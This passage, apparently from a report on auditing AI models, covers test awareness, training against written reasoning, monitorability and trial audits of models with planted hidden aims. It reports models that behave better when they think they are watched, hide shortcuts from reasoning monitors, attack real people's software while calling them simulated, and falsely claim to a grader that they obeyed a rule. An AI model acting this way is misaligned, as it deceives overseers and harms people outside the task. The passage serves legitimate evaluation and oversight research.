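### Suppressing the signs of awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic had already tried removing a model's internal signs that it knew it was being tested, to find out how this knowledge affects behaviour. Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions) in Anthropic's tests. But the model also recognised tests far better than its predecessors had, so it might have behaved well because it knew it was being tested.

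The researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user. The difference between the two is a direction, v. They then subtracted v during the runs they wanted to study:

new h = h − k × v

Here h is the activation list and k sets how strongly v is subtracted from it. If the test prompt gives activations of (4, 1) and the user prompt gives (1, 1), their difference v is (3, 0). With k at 1, subtracting v changes an activation list of (5, 2) to (2, 2).

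Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. It also reports that sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation" had grown stronger during training. This suggests that training had made the model better at recognising tests.

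How much a rise from zero means depends on the number of runs. If there were 100 runs in each condition, a model with a true rate of 3% would produce no misaligned runs about one time in 20, so a rise to 1% could easily be chance, unlike a rise to 9%.

Even a clear rise in misbehavior might have another cause, because subtracting a direction may push the model into states it never reaches by itself. Anthropic later repeated the experiment on a newer Claude model with controls. Its report, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, said that suppressing the direction led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior", while random directions had much smaller effects. With the direction suppressed, the newer model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did normally, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

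The random directions make general disruption an unlikely explanation, but they do not show that v carries only awareness of tests. A model may become more cautious when it detects something suspicious in a prompt, even if it does not suspect a test, and v may carry some of that caution. Removing v could then increase misbehaviour even if the model did not treat tests as special.

The experiment is still good reason to distrust the original score of zero, because a modest change to the model's activations brought misaligned behaviour back. But it doesn't establish precisely how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The true rate could be higher than the one measured, since the suppression was incomplete and the model still mentioned a test in up to 40% of runs in some conditions. It could also be lower if the intervention reduced the model's caution as well.

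### Why recognising a test need not change behaviour

A model that always refuses to help with fraud will also refuse when it recognises a test. cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for how far a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its guidance for Claude. Claude may point out that a situation looks like a test, but should behave as if the consequences may be real.

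A model can also recognise a test without recognising which behaviour is rewarded. During the training in which o3's awareness rose tenfold, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended about where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model may correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, including the dangerous ones it must reject to pass.

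Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested this directly at OpenAI. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks in which they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was measuring.

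The researchers then changed what they told the models. Saying that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference to the success rate, but stating the evaluation's true objective or a false one shifted it substantially, in opposite directions.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model for general use, on a programming task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. When a line was added to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The large drop for Fable 5.2 is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that what matters is telling the model what a benchmark measures, since the added line also did that. peralice calls the work very tentative,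 and the comparison rests on a single task.

Other experiments changed the model's reasoning. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes training o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, while the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The Decoder reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed mentions of a test from the model's reasoning and decreased when they added them, so awareness of being tested did affect behaviour here.

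Greater awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain most of o3's improvement. The additional aware runs made up 2.2% of the total, so even if all of them would otherwise have contained a covert action, they could account for at most 2.2 points of the 12.6-point drop in covert actions. For o4-mini, a smaller model, covert actions fell from 8.7% to 0.3% and mentions of a test rose from 0.9% to 5.5%, so awareness could account for up to 4.6 of the 8.4 points. Awareness that the models didn't mention could explain more of the drop in both models.

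A model's belief that it is being tested can also make it behave worse, and the belief may be false. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

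An auditor therefore learns little from how often a model is aware of being tested. The useful figure is the difference in behaviour between inputs that reveal a test and matching inputs that do not. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of this difference. The direction matters because Anthropic's tests probably made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was, while the tests in Hsu and Arnesen's study made all six models look less safe than they were in use.

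### Training on written reasoning

Training can make an auditor's evidence less reliable, and better tests would not help. For example, developers who want to discourage a model from taking shortcuts in its training tasks might penalize it for what it writes in its reasoning rather than for what it does.

The model may then mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. Someone who judged the training only by the model's reasoning would mistake this for an improvement.

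A model does not need to plan any concealment for this to happen. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point. Honest work succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average, while a shortcut always succeeds. A penalty of 0.8 applies whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut:

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | With a penalty on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
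| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned the most reward. Without the penalty, a shortcut earns the same whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning, but with the penalty, unmentioned shortcuts earn the most. Some runs will move from open shortcuts to honest work, as the developers wanted, but the reward favours unmentioned shortcuts more strongly. A penalty on the shortcut itself would reduce the reward for both mentioned and unmentioned shortcuts to 0.2 and leave honest work as the best choice, provided that the developers could detect shortcuts without reading the reasoning.

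After the training, reasoning that mentions no shortcut is also weaker evidence that the model took none. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 20 of every 100 runs and mentions 16 of them. Of the 84 runs with no mention, 4 contain a shortcut, or about 5%. If training leaves the number of shortcuts unchanged but the model now mentions only 2, then 18 of the 98 runs with no mention contain one, or about 18%. Finding no mention then barely lowers the auditor's estimate from the original rate of 20%.

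It can be hard to tell whether training has improved a model or made it less open. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late stage of o3's capability training with the released model, which had also gone through safety training. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and metagaming (reasoning about graders) fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The released model did behave better on this test, but it might have either stopped reasoning about graders or only stopped writing that reasoning down. In the second case, its good behaviour could depend on expecting someone to check. The researchers could not yet tell which had happened.

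### Keeping some readings out of training

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, researchers from several leading companies and institutes called written reasoning a useful but fragile source of evidence and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Developers can protect such evidence by keeping the readings that auditors rely on out of decisions about what to reward in training.

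Under this rule, a developer who finds a model reasoning about how to cheat cannot simply train that reasoning away, and has to fix the task that rewarded cheating. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes a conflict between the rule and process supervision, a training method that rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers. Process supervision might make models safer, but it may require training on the text that monitors read. The Forum acknowledges that future research could show that its benefits outweigh the harm to monitoring.

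Developers also break the rule without meaning to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a report that Anthropic published in August 2026, Zvi lists the exposure of written reasoning to "grading pressure" among the matters it covers. The pressure can also be indirect. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning looks cleanest, it has selected for clean-looking reasoning without penalising any reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a similar loop in which developers turn misbehaviour caught in use into new tests, then adjust the model until it passes them. This process leaves in place any misbehaviour that the tests miss.

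#### Whether the rule also applies to probes

A probe reads a model's activations, which the model cannot omit the way it can omit a sentence from its written reasoning. But training can change activations too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against probes, like training against written reasoning, may make a model better at avoiding detection, though they report no experiment on this.

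Redundancy gives some reason to take the warning seriously. If either of two neurons is enough to cause a behaviour and a probe reads only one of them, a penalty on the probe's score can silence that neuron while the behaviour continues through the other. If the behaviour depends entirely on the activity the probe reads, the penalty can lower the score only by changing the behaviour. The result of training against a probe therefore depends on how much the behaviour relies on the activity the probe reads, which an auditor rarely knows.

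The best related evidence comes from unlearning, where most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seem to have hidden knowledge of cyberattacks without removing it. Developers who use these methods train against a model's answers rather than probe scores, so the result does not show how often probes would fail. But it does show that training can stop one measurement from detecting something that is still available inside the model.

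Tools that describe activations in prose could have the same problem. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach worries that if developers rewarded models for harmless-looking descriptions, the models would learn to satisfy the reader. This is an opinion, but such a reward would create the same kind of incentive as a penalty on written reasoning.

A developer who wants to train against a probe can set aside a different reading of the model, use it neither for rewards nor for choosing between versions, and check it at the end. If the probe used in training shows an improvement and the reserved reading does not, the improvement is suspect. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because both may rely on the same activity. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are testing other detection methods on the metagaming that models still write down, because they expect it may not remain visible.

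### Harder problems with nothing written down

Written reasoning can become less useful to auditors even if nobody trains on it. A language model's forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of calculation it can do before producing the next token. When the model writes down an intermediate result, later passes can build on it. Hard problems therefore tend to require written steps, which an auditor can read. As models come to do more within each pass, they need fewer written steps, which leaves auditors less to read.

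AISI tested models on mathematics problems that they had to answer without written working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and the test covered only mathematics, so they don't show how much planning a model could do unseen in other work.

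AISI also found that recent models could keep specified content out of their reasoning more reliably than earlier ones when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, without such an instruction. OpenAI found in its own tests that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which left less evidence to examine.

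AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some of them faster than AISI's researchers had expected. But written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning still showed what they were doing.

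AISI likewise considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. If a model carries out a complicated attack over many hours and an auditor finds nothing suspicious in its reasoning, that is some evidence that the model did not plan the attack, because so much planning would be hard to do without writing. The same finding is much weaker evidence about a single choice, such as whether to answer a question honestly, because the model could have decided before writing anything.

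## Trial audits on models with planted flaws

An auditor who finds no hidden aim in an ordinary model cannot tell whether there was none or the audit missed it. Audits of ordinary models therefore cannot show how often a method misses flaws, or whether examining a model's internals reduces the misses. Researchers instead test auditing methods on models in which they have deliberately planted flaws. In these trials, internal tools have sometimes found flaws that questioning the model missed, but the best questioning methods have often done better.

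### How a trial audit works

The sandbagging game at the UK AI Security Institute was one such trial. The usual design has three steps:

1. A red team trains a model to have a fault, and often also trains it to deny the fault when asked.
2. A blue team, which doesn't know what the fault is, studies the model with a fixed set of tools and limited time.
3. The blue team submits its findings, and the organisers compare them with the fault they planted.

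To measure how much a tool helps, the organisers need many audits with it and many without, more than human teams can supply. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people cannot replay a game once they know the answer, that they differ in skill, and that expert auditors are hard to recruit in large numbers. Anthropic therefore built auditing agents, language models that use the tools by themselves. Each run starts from the same state with no memory of earlier ones, so the organisers can repeat a trial as often as their budget allows.

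A trial also needs harmless models to measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic with five models, three of them trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would produce that result one time in 32. But nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing. In the sandbagging game, where the faulty models concealed their abilities, the blue team at first suspected all three harmless models.

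### A model trained to please its grader

Marks and colleagues ran a well-known trial of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to have a hidden aim, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model is a second network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of a person. If it has a bias, such as scoring long answers too highly, the language model can earn high scores by exploiting the bias instead of helping the user.

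Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the flaws were planted in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first trained on text that included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but one was an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

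*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in a trial audit of a model with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. To succeed, a team had to find the single aim behind those habits. One failure among four teams is too little evidence to say which tool or what kind of access decided the result, because the failure could also have come from a lack of skill or bad luck.

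Repeated runs by agents are more informative. Anthropic gave its agent a chat interface, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. That is about as good as making four independent attempts and always recognising a correct answer, which would succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87^4). Anthropic warns that the scores may be unrepresentative because it also used this game while developing the agent.

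### Whether the training data gave the flaw away

Anthropic found that winning depended on both the data search and the interpretability tools, but the two may have served the same purpose. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the flawed model's own training data, which included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that such an autoencoder may be little more than a complicated way of searching the training data for evidence of the flaw.

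They ran a new trial on the same model to separate the two explanations. The auditing agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose, on generic text only. Then they varied which tools and training data the agent could use.

Anthropic reports that, without any training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder uncovered the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without it did so in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the descriptions of the model's activations, which identified the habit as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model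 bias, and it did not reliably help in any version of the trial.

The invented documents were in the text from the first stage of training. Agents that could search only that text often tried "reward model" as a query and found the documents almost at once, so the natural language autoencoder gave them no benefit. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed that faults come from later training and mostly searched there. The autoencoder did raise their success rate.

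Access to training data therefore explains much of what the earlier internal tools achieved in this game, but it can't explain the successes of agents that had none. There are three reasons not to make too much of those successes:

- The tool read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. A version trained two-thirds of the way through did not mention reward models, though it often mentioned particular biases. An auditor facing an unknown fault would have no such hint about where to look.
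- The researchers changed the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which the older rules had undervalued. The change is reasonable, and they fixed the rules before scoring all the runs, but it favours the kind of evidence that this tool produces.
- The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to its cause.

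The 12% to 15% also can't be set beside the 13% from Anthropic's earlier trial, since the agents and their software were different.

### AuditBench

A trial with one model may show only which tool suits that model. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with planted flaws from Llama 3.3 70B, each playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They combined 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

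Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any training against confession, the models trained on conversations admitted their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents admitted it on about 51%. The stronger of the two methods of training against confession, which also penalised confessions, reduced these rates to about 1% and 2% respectively.

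The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most versions it had one further tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With 16 runs on each model, every score below summarises 896 runs:

| What the agent had besides chat | Needs access to activations | Success rate |
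|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | No | 58.0% |
| Imitated users, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user imitation, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With a forced opening, its reply begins with words the auditor has chosen. An ordinary chat window doesn't offer these methods, but they don't require reading activations. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, all three did about as well as chat alone. The gain came from a second model that produced a wide variety of inputs.

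Each agent could write the same number of tokens, but this limit did not cover tool output, the helper model's work or the computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder. The comparison might therefore come out differently if each agent used the same total amount of computation.

The five internal tools helped on one group of models, those with flaws planted through documents and weaker training against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the same weaker training but flaws planted through conversations, the tools made less than a point of difference. On models with stronger training against confession, agents with internal tools did between 3 and 4 points worse than agents with chat alone.

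### Where internal tools helped and where they misled

One model had a planted scepticism of AI regulation that appeared only when a conversation turned to particular laws. In the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the auditing agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 15 with each of two outside tools. The model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools, so the results may overstate how well all the tools work.

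Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped. Three of them read activations from 50 generic prompts, which presumably never triggered the behaviour. When the helper had the model imitate users, the model played people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated such people with how it treated others, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

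Sometimes the agent failed to follow up on a good clue from an internal tool. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that just returned the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating.

Steering towards honesty did the most harm. The tool steers the model along the difference in activations between honest and dishonest answers, and shows the agent the altered answer beside the normal one. The altered answers often contained confessions to faults the model didn't have, and agents spent their time on these false leads. An auditor who believed such a confession would be reporting an effect of the steering.

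Outside tools could also distract agents. When given results from Petri, agents found one model's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone, because they relied on Petri's transcripts and asked about a third as many questions of their own. The results did help them detect another model's habit of deferring to users, which they found in 41 runs with Petri's results and 17 with chat alone.

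These scores depend on both the tool and the agent using it. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. A patient human or a stronger model might make better use of a list of features than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Anthropic cautions that its agents sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, which makes it hard to tell which tools would help human auditors.

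The scoring was also generous. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour and the agent got ten guesses, so the 58% success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would flag a harmless model.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The main objection to all these trials is that planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their own models have this limitation. They cite Minder and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely.

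Shone and Dunlap look for the neurons behind a fine-tuned behaviour by comparing each neuron in the model before and after fine-tuning. They tested this method on models with backdoors, models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, and report that it helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. But the auditor needs the earlier model, and if that model already had the fault, the comparison may not reveal it. When researchers plant a fault by fine-tuning, they have an earlier model without the fault to use in the comparison.

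Planting a flaw can leave other clues. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stronger. Those models had trained on thousands of documents describing their own fault, in a format much like the one this tool uses. The model that Marks and colleagues built was also trained on documents describing its fault. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version of the game, an agent won by showing that the model contained knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon. An auditor could not find such knowledge in a model whose fault nobody had written about.

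Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flawed models. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. That 29-point gap is larger than the 22.5 points that the best tool added overall. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group, if any, resembles a commercial model with a real fault.

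Planting a fault also alters the model in unrelated ways. Each AuditBench model went through two rounds of extra training, either of which could have weakened it or given it unintended habits. Sheshadri and colleagues checked for both problems. Llama's own quirks also remained. An agent could therefore correctly report a fault that nobody had planted and still fail the trial.

Real faults may not be harder to find, though. The researchers trained these models not to reveal their faults when questioned. A model whose fault arose by accident may have had no such training, so it might simply describe the fault when asked.

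Sheshadri and colleagues respond to the objection by recommending that each tool be tested on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows what future faults will look like. They would distrust a tool that works on only one kind of model. That makes the trials more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how many real faults an audit would catch. A tool's failures in these trials may also be a better guide to how it handles real faults than its successes are. If planted faults are easier to find, a tool that misses most of them will probably miss most real ones too.

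Internal tools have also helped with faults that nobody planted. For example, descriptions of activations helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give another example from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions to complete a programming task without macros, which are named shortcuts for pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. Nothing it wrote explained why, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

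In both cases, however, people could see the misbehaviour without opening the model, by noticing an answer in Russian or finding the macro in the script. The internal readings suggested a cause, and Lindsey also stresses this use when describing how Anthropic's team now investigates incidents. These cases are good evidence that internal tools can help explain a real fault once somebody has noticed it, but weaker evidence that the tools would find a fault nobody had noticed. They also cannot show how many unnoticed faults the tools have missed.

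## What to require of an audit and how to judge its report

The organisers of a trial audit know which fault they planted, so they can count how often auditors find it. A regulator or customer who receives an audit of a commercial model has no answer to check it against, and has to judge the audit by how the auditor worked. How the auditor could work depends first on what access the developer gave.

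### How much access to require

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that it is the minimum an auditor should have, and that it strikes a good balance between the auditor's needs and the developer's.

One argument for deeper access is that it helps auditors find attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An auditor with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer. This search often produces strings that look like gibberish and that a human tester would almost never try. Casper and colleagues note that researchers built some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to open models, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones.

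An auditor with white-box access can also attack the activations directly. If a model behaves safely even then, that is stronger evidence of safety than safe behaviour on a set of prompts. A failure is harder to interpret, because the altered activations may be ones that no prompt produces.

An auditor who can only query a system can't study the model separately from its filters, or tell whether the model or a filter stopped a harmful answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the system's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place.

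Casper and colleagues overstate the value of internal access in one of their examples. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. Casper and colleagues say that if no classifier could tell from the activations which kind of user was writing, this would be stronger evidence against the suspicion than any set of example conversations. But a classifier can fail to find information that the model uses. A linear probe, for example, fails when the answer depends on whether two activations differ.

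Cen and Alur begin by comparing what a developer could give an auditor. Training data, the training procedure and the model's design without its weights are all informative. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the training procedure might have questioned that choice earlier. But the same data or procedure can produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor needs access to the trained model to find out what that particular model does.

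Black-box access carries little risk because the developer's code and weights stay secret. An auditor also needs less technical skill to send queries than to study a network's interior. A regulator can apply the same test to systems with different designs and keep using it after a developer changes a design.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient. For instance, it does not reveal what the developers intended or why a system rejected a particular applicant. But outputs are enough to calculate the selection rates that New York City's law on hiring tools covers.

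Another of their examples requires that no input in a given set produce an output more harmful than some limit. A single bad output proves a violation, but queries alone cannot prove that a language model complies, because there are too many possible prompts to try. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point.

Deeper access does not guarantee a better audit. In the AuditBench trials, the most successful tools did not read activations, although they needed more access than an ordinary chat window gives. Casper and colleagues themselves describe white-box access as necessary but not sufficient for rigour.

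### Whether behaviour in an audit matches behaviour in use

Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but a reviewer should not accept this claim for current language models. They contrast such an audit with one of human recruiters, who could judge test applications more fairly than usual because they know someone is checking.

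If the auditor queries the system that everyone else uses, the outputs are guaranteed to be what that system produces, but only for the inputs tested. To extend the result to other inputs, the auditor has to assume that the test inputs resemble real ones in every respect that affects the model's behaviour.

Models that recognise tests violate this assumption, so they behave more like the human recruiters. In peralice's test, Claude Fable 5.2 took far fewer forbidden shortcuts when the prompt mentioned a benchmark than when that line was left out. An auditor who used only the prompt with that line would have reported a figure based on genuine outputs, but it would have been a poor guide to other runs.

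A reviewer cannot correct for this by assuming that models always behave better when tested, because the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study behaved worse.

The claim is more plausible for the hiring tools that Cen and Alur often use as examples. When a tool scores one application at a time, its input may contain nothing that reveals a test, especially if the auditor uses real applications. Cen and Alur also list a problem for future work: how to guarantee that audit evidence reflects a system's behaviour after deployment. That describes the situation more accurately than their earlier guarantee.

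White-box access lets the auditor look for signs of test awareness in the activations and try suppressing them. It does not solve the problem, because the auditor still has to give the model some input, and that input may look like a test. Information about how people use the system may help at least as much, since the auditor can use it to write test prompts that resemble ordinary requests.

### Deep access without a copy of the weights

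Developers worry that an audit could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk while still letting auditors work with a model's internals.

One way to give an auditor access to a model is through an API built for research. The auditor sends instructions to the developer's servers, which run them on the model and return the results. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access if the auditor can run any white-box method but cannot copy the weights. OpenAI had already offered a limited version, which let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights.

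The developer must still control what the servers return. Suppose an auditor asks for an activation, which is 3, and for the product of that activation and one weight, which is 1.2. The weight must then be 0.4. Someone who repeated this for every connection could rebuild the model. A developer has good reason to refuse some requests, but could also use security as an excuse to refuse embarrassing ones. Casper and colleagues want a process in which the developer can object to a request and somebody settles the dispute.

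Another proposal gives the auditor complete access to a mock model and mock data. The auditor uses them to write and debug tests, then submits the tests to run on the real model. This suits an auditor who already knows what to measure. It is less useful for exploring, because the mock model won't contain the real one's faults. The auditor also needs evidence that the tests ran on the right weights, such as a hash of the weights file.

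Auditors can have unrestricted access if they work in a secure room at the developer's offices. There they can follow up a surprising result at once instead of negotiating a new request. Other industries accept the cost of on-site inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

Contracts and laws can add protection. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses and agree on terms of engagement with each client, and US law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But they are unsure whether, without new laws, developers could hold auditors to security rules as firmly as they hold employees.

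Designing an API that was comprehensive, flexible and secure was still an open research problem in 2024. Even so, given the existing options, the risk of theft is a better reason to control copies of a model than to keep auditors out. If a developer cites security as its reason for allowing only queries, a reviewer can ask why it did not offer a secure room.

### What the auditor should report

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditor's access and methods. A reviewer should look for the following information, in this order:

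1. Which version of the model the auditor examined, with a hash of the weights file if possible, and which deployed system the findings are meant to cover. The auditor should describe that system's instructions, tools, filters and numerical precision, and explain how they checked that it runs the same model.
2. What access the developer gave and what it refused. This includes training data and internal test results as well as weights and activations. The auditor should also state how long the work lasted, who ran the computations, and whether the developer saw the test prompts beforehand.
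3. What the auditor read, removed, replaced or retrained, with the layers, token positions and prompts involved. Unsuccessful attempts belong here too. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a faultless model, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20).
4. How the auditor checked whether each alteration had side effects that could explain the result.
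5. Which claim each result supports, and for which inputs.

The last two items depend on the method:

| Method | Check to report | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations with a probe | Accuracy on material unlike the examples used to fit the probe | The activations contain the information |
| Ablation | The effect with a second replacement value, and with later components held at their normal outputs | The model uses the component on the tested inputs |
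| Activation patching | The effect on new pairs of inputs, and how much remains when later neurons stay within their ordinary ranges | The component carries the information that the auditor meant to change |
| Fine-tuning | The gain from the same training in a control model that lacks the ability | The original model probably had the ability already |
| Studying a substitute model | The effect of making the matching change in the original | The original relies on a similar mechanism for those inputs |
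| Behavioural testing | Behaviour on matching inputs without signs of a test | The model behaves this way on inputs like those tested |

Specific wording helps readers see what a result has not ruled out. Suppose an auditor of a hiring model removes the component that carries an applicant's postcode and finds no change in the scores. The report could say, "On 2,000 applications, we replaced this component's output with its average and then with its output on another application. No score changed by more than one point." This is better than "The model does not use postcodes", which is too broad. A reviewer can then ask whether another component might have supplied the postcode.

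No single result in the table can show that a model has no hidden fault. To judge a claim that a model has none, a reviewer needs to know how often the auditor's method misses faults.

### What a clean result is worth

A reviewer should first find out what the auditor presumed. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the tester keeps a starting assumption unless the evidence against it is strong enough. If the evidence is inconclusive, an auditor who presumed that the system complies with a rule will pass it, and one who presumed that it doesn't will fail it.

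If an audit presumes compliance, weak evidence favours the developer. Suppose a rule allows a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women to differ by at most 5 percentage points, and the true difference is 15. The auditor has records for only 20 men and 20 women, and the tool selected about half of them. To keep the chance of failing a compliant tool to at most 5%, the auditor can declare a violation only if the measured difference exceeds about 31 points, so the tool will usually pass. With 2,000 people in each group, a measured difference of about 8 points is enough, and the tool will almost certainly fail.

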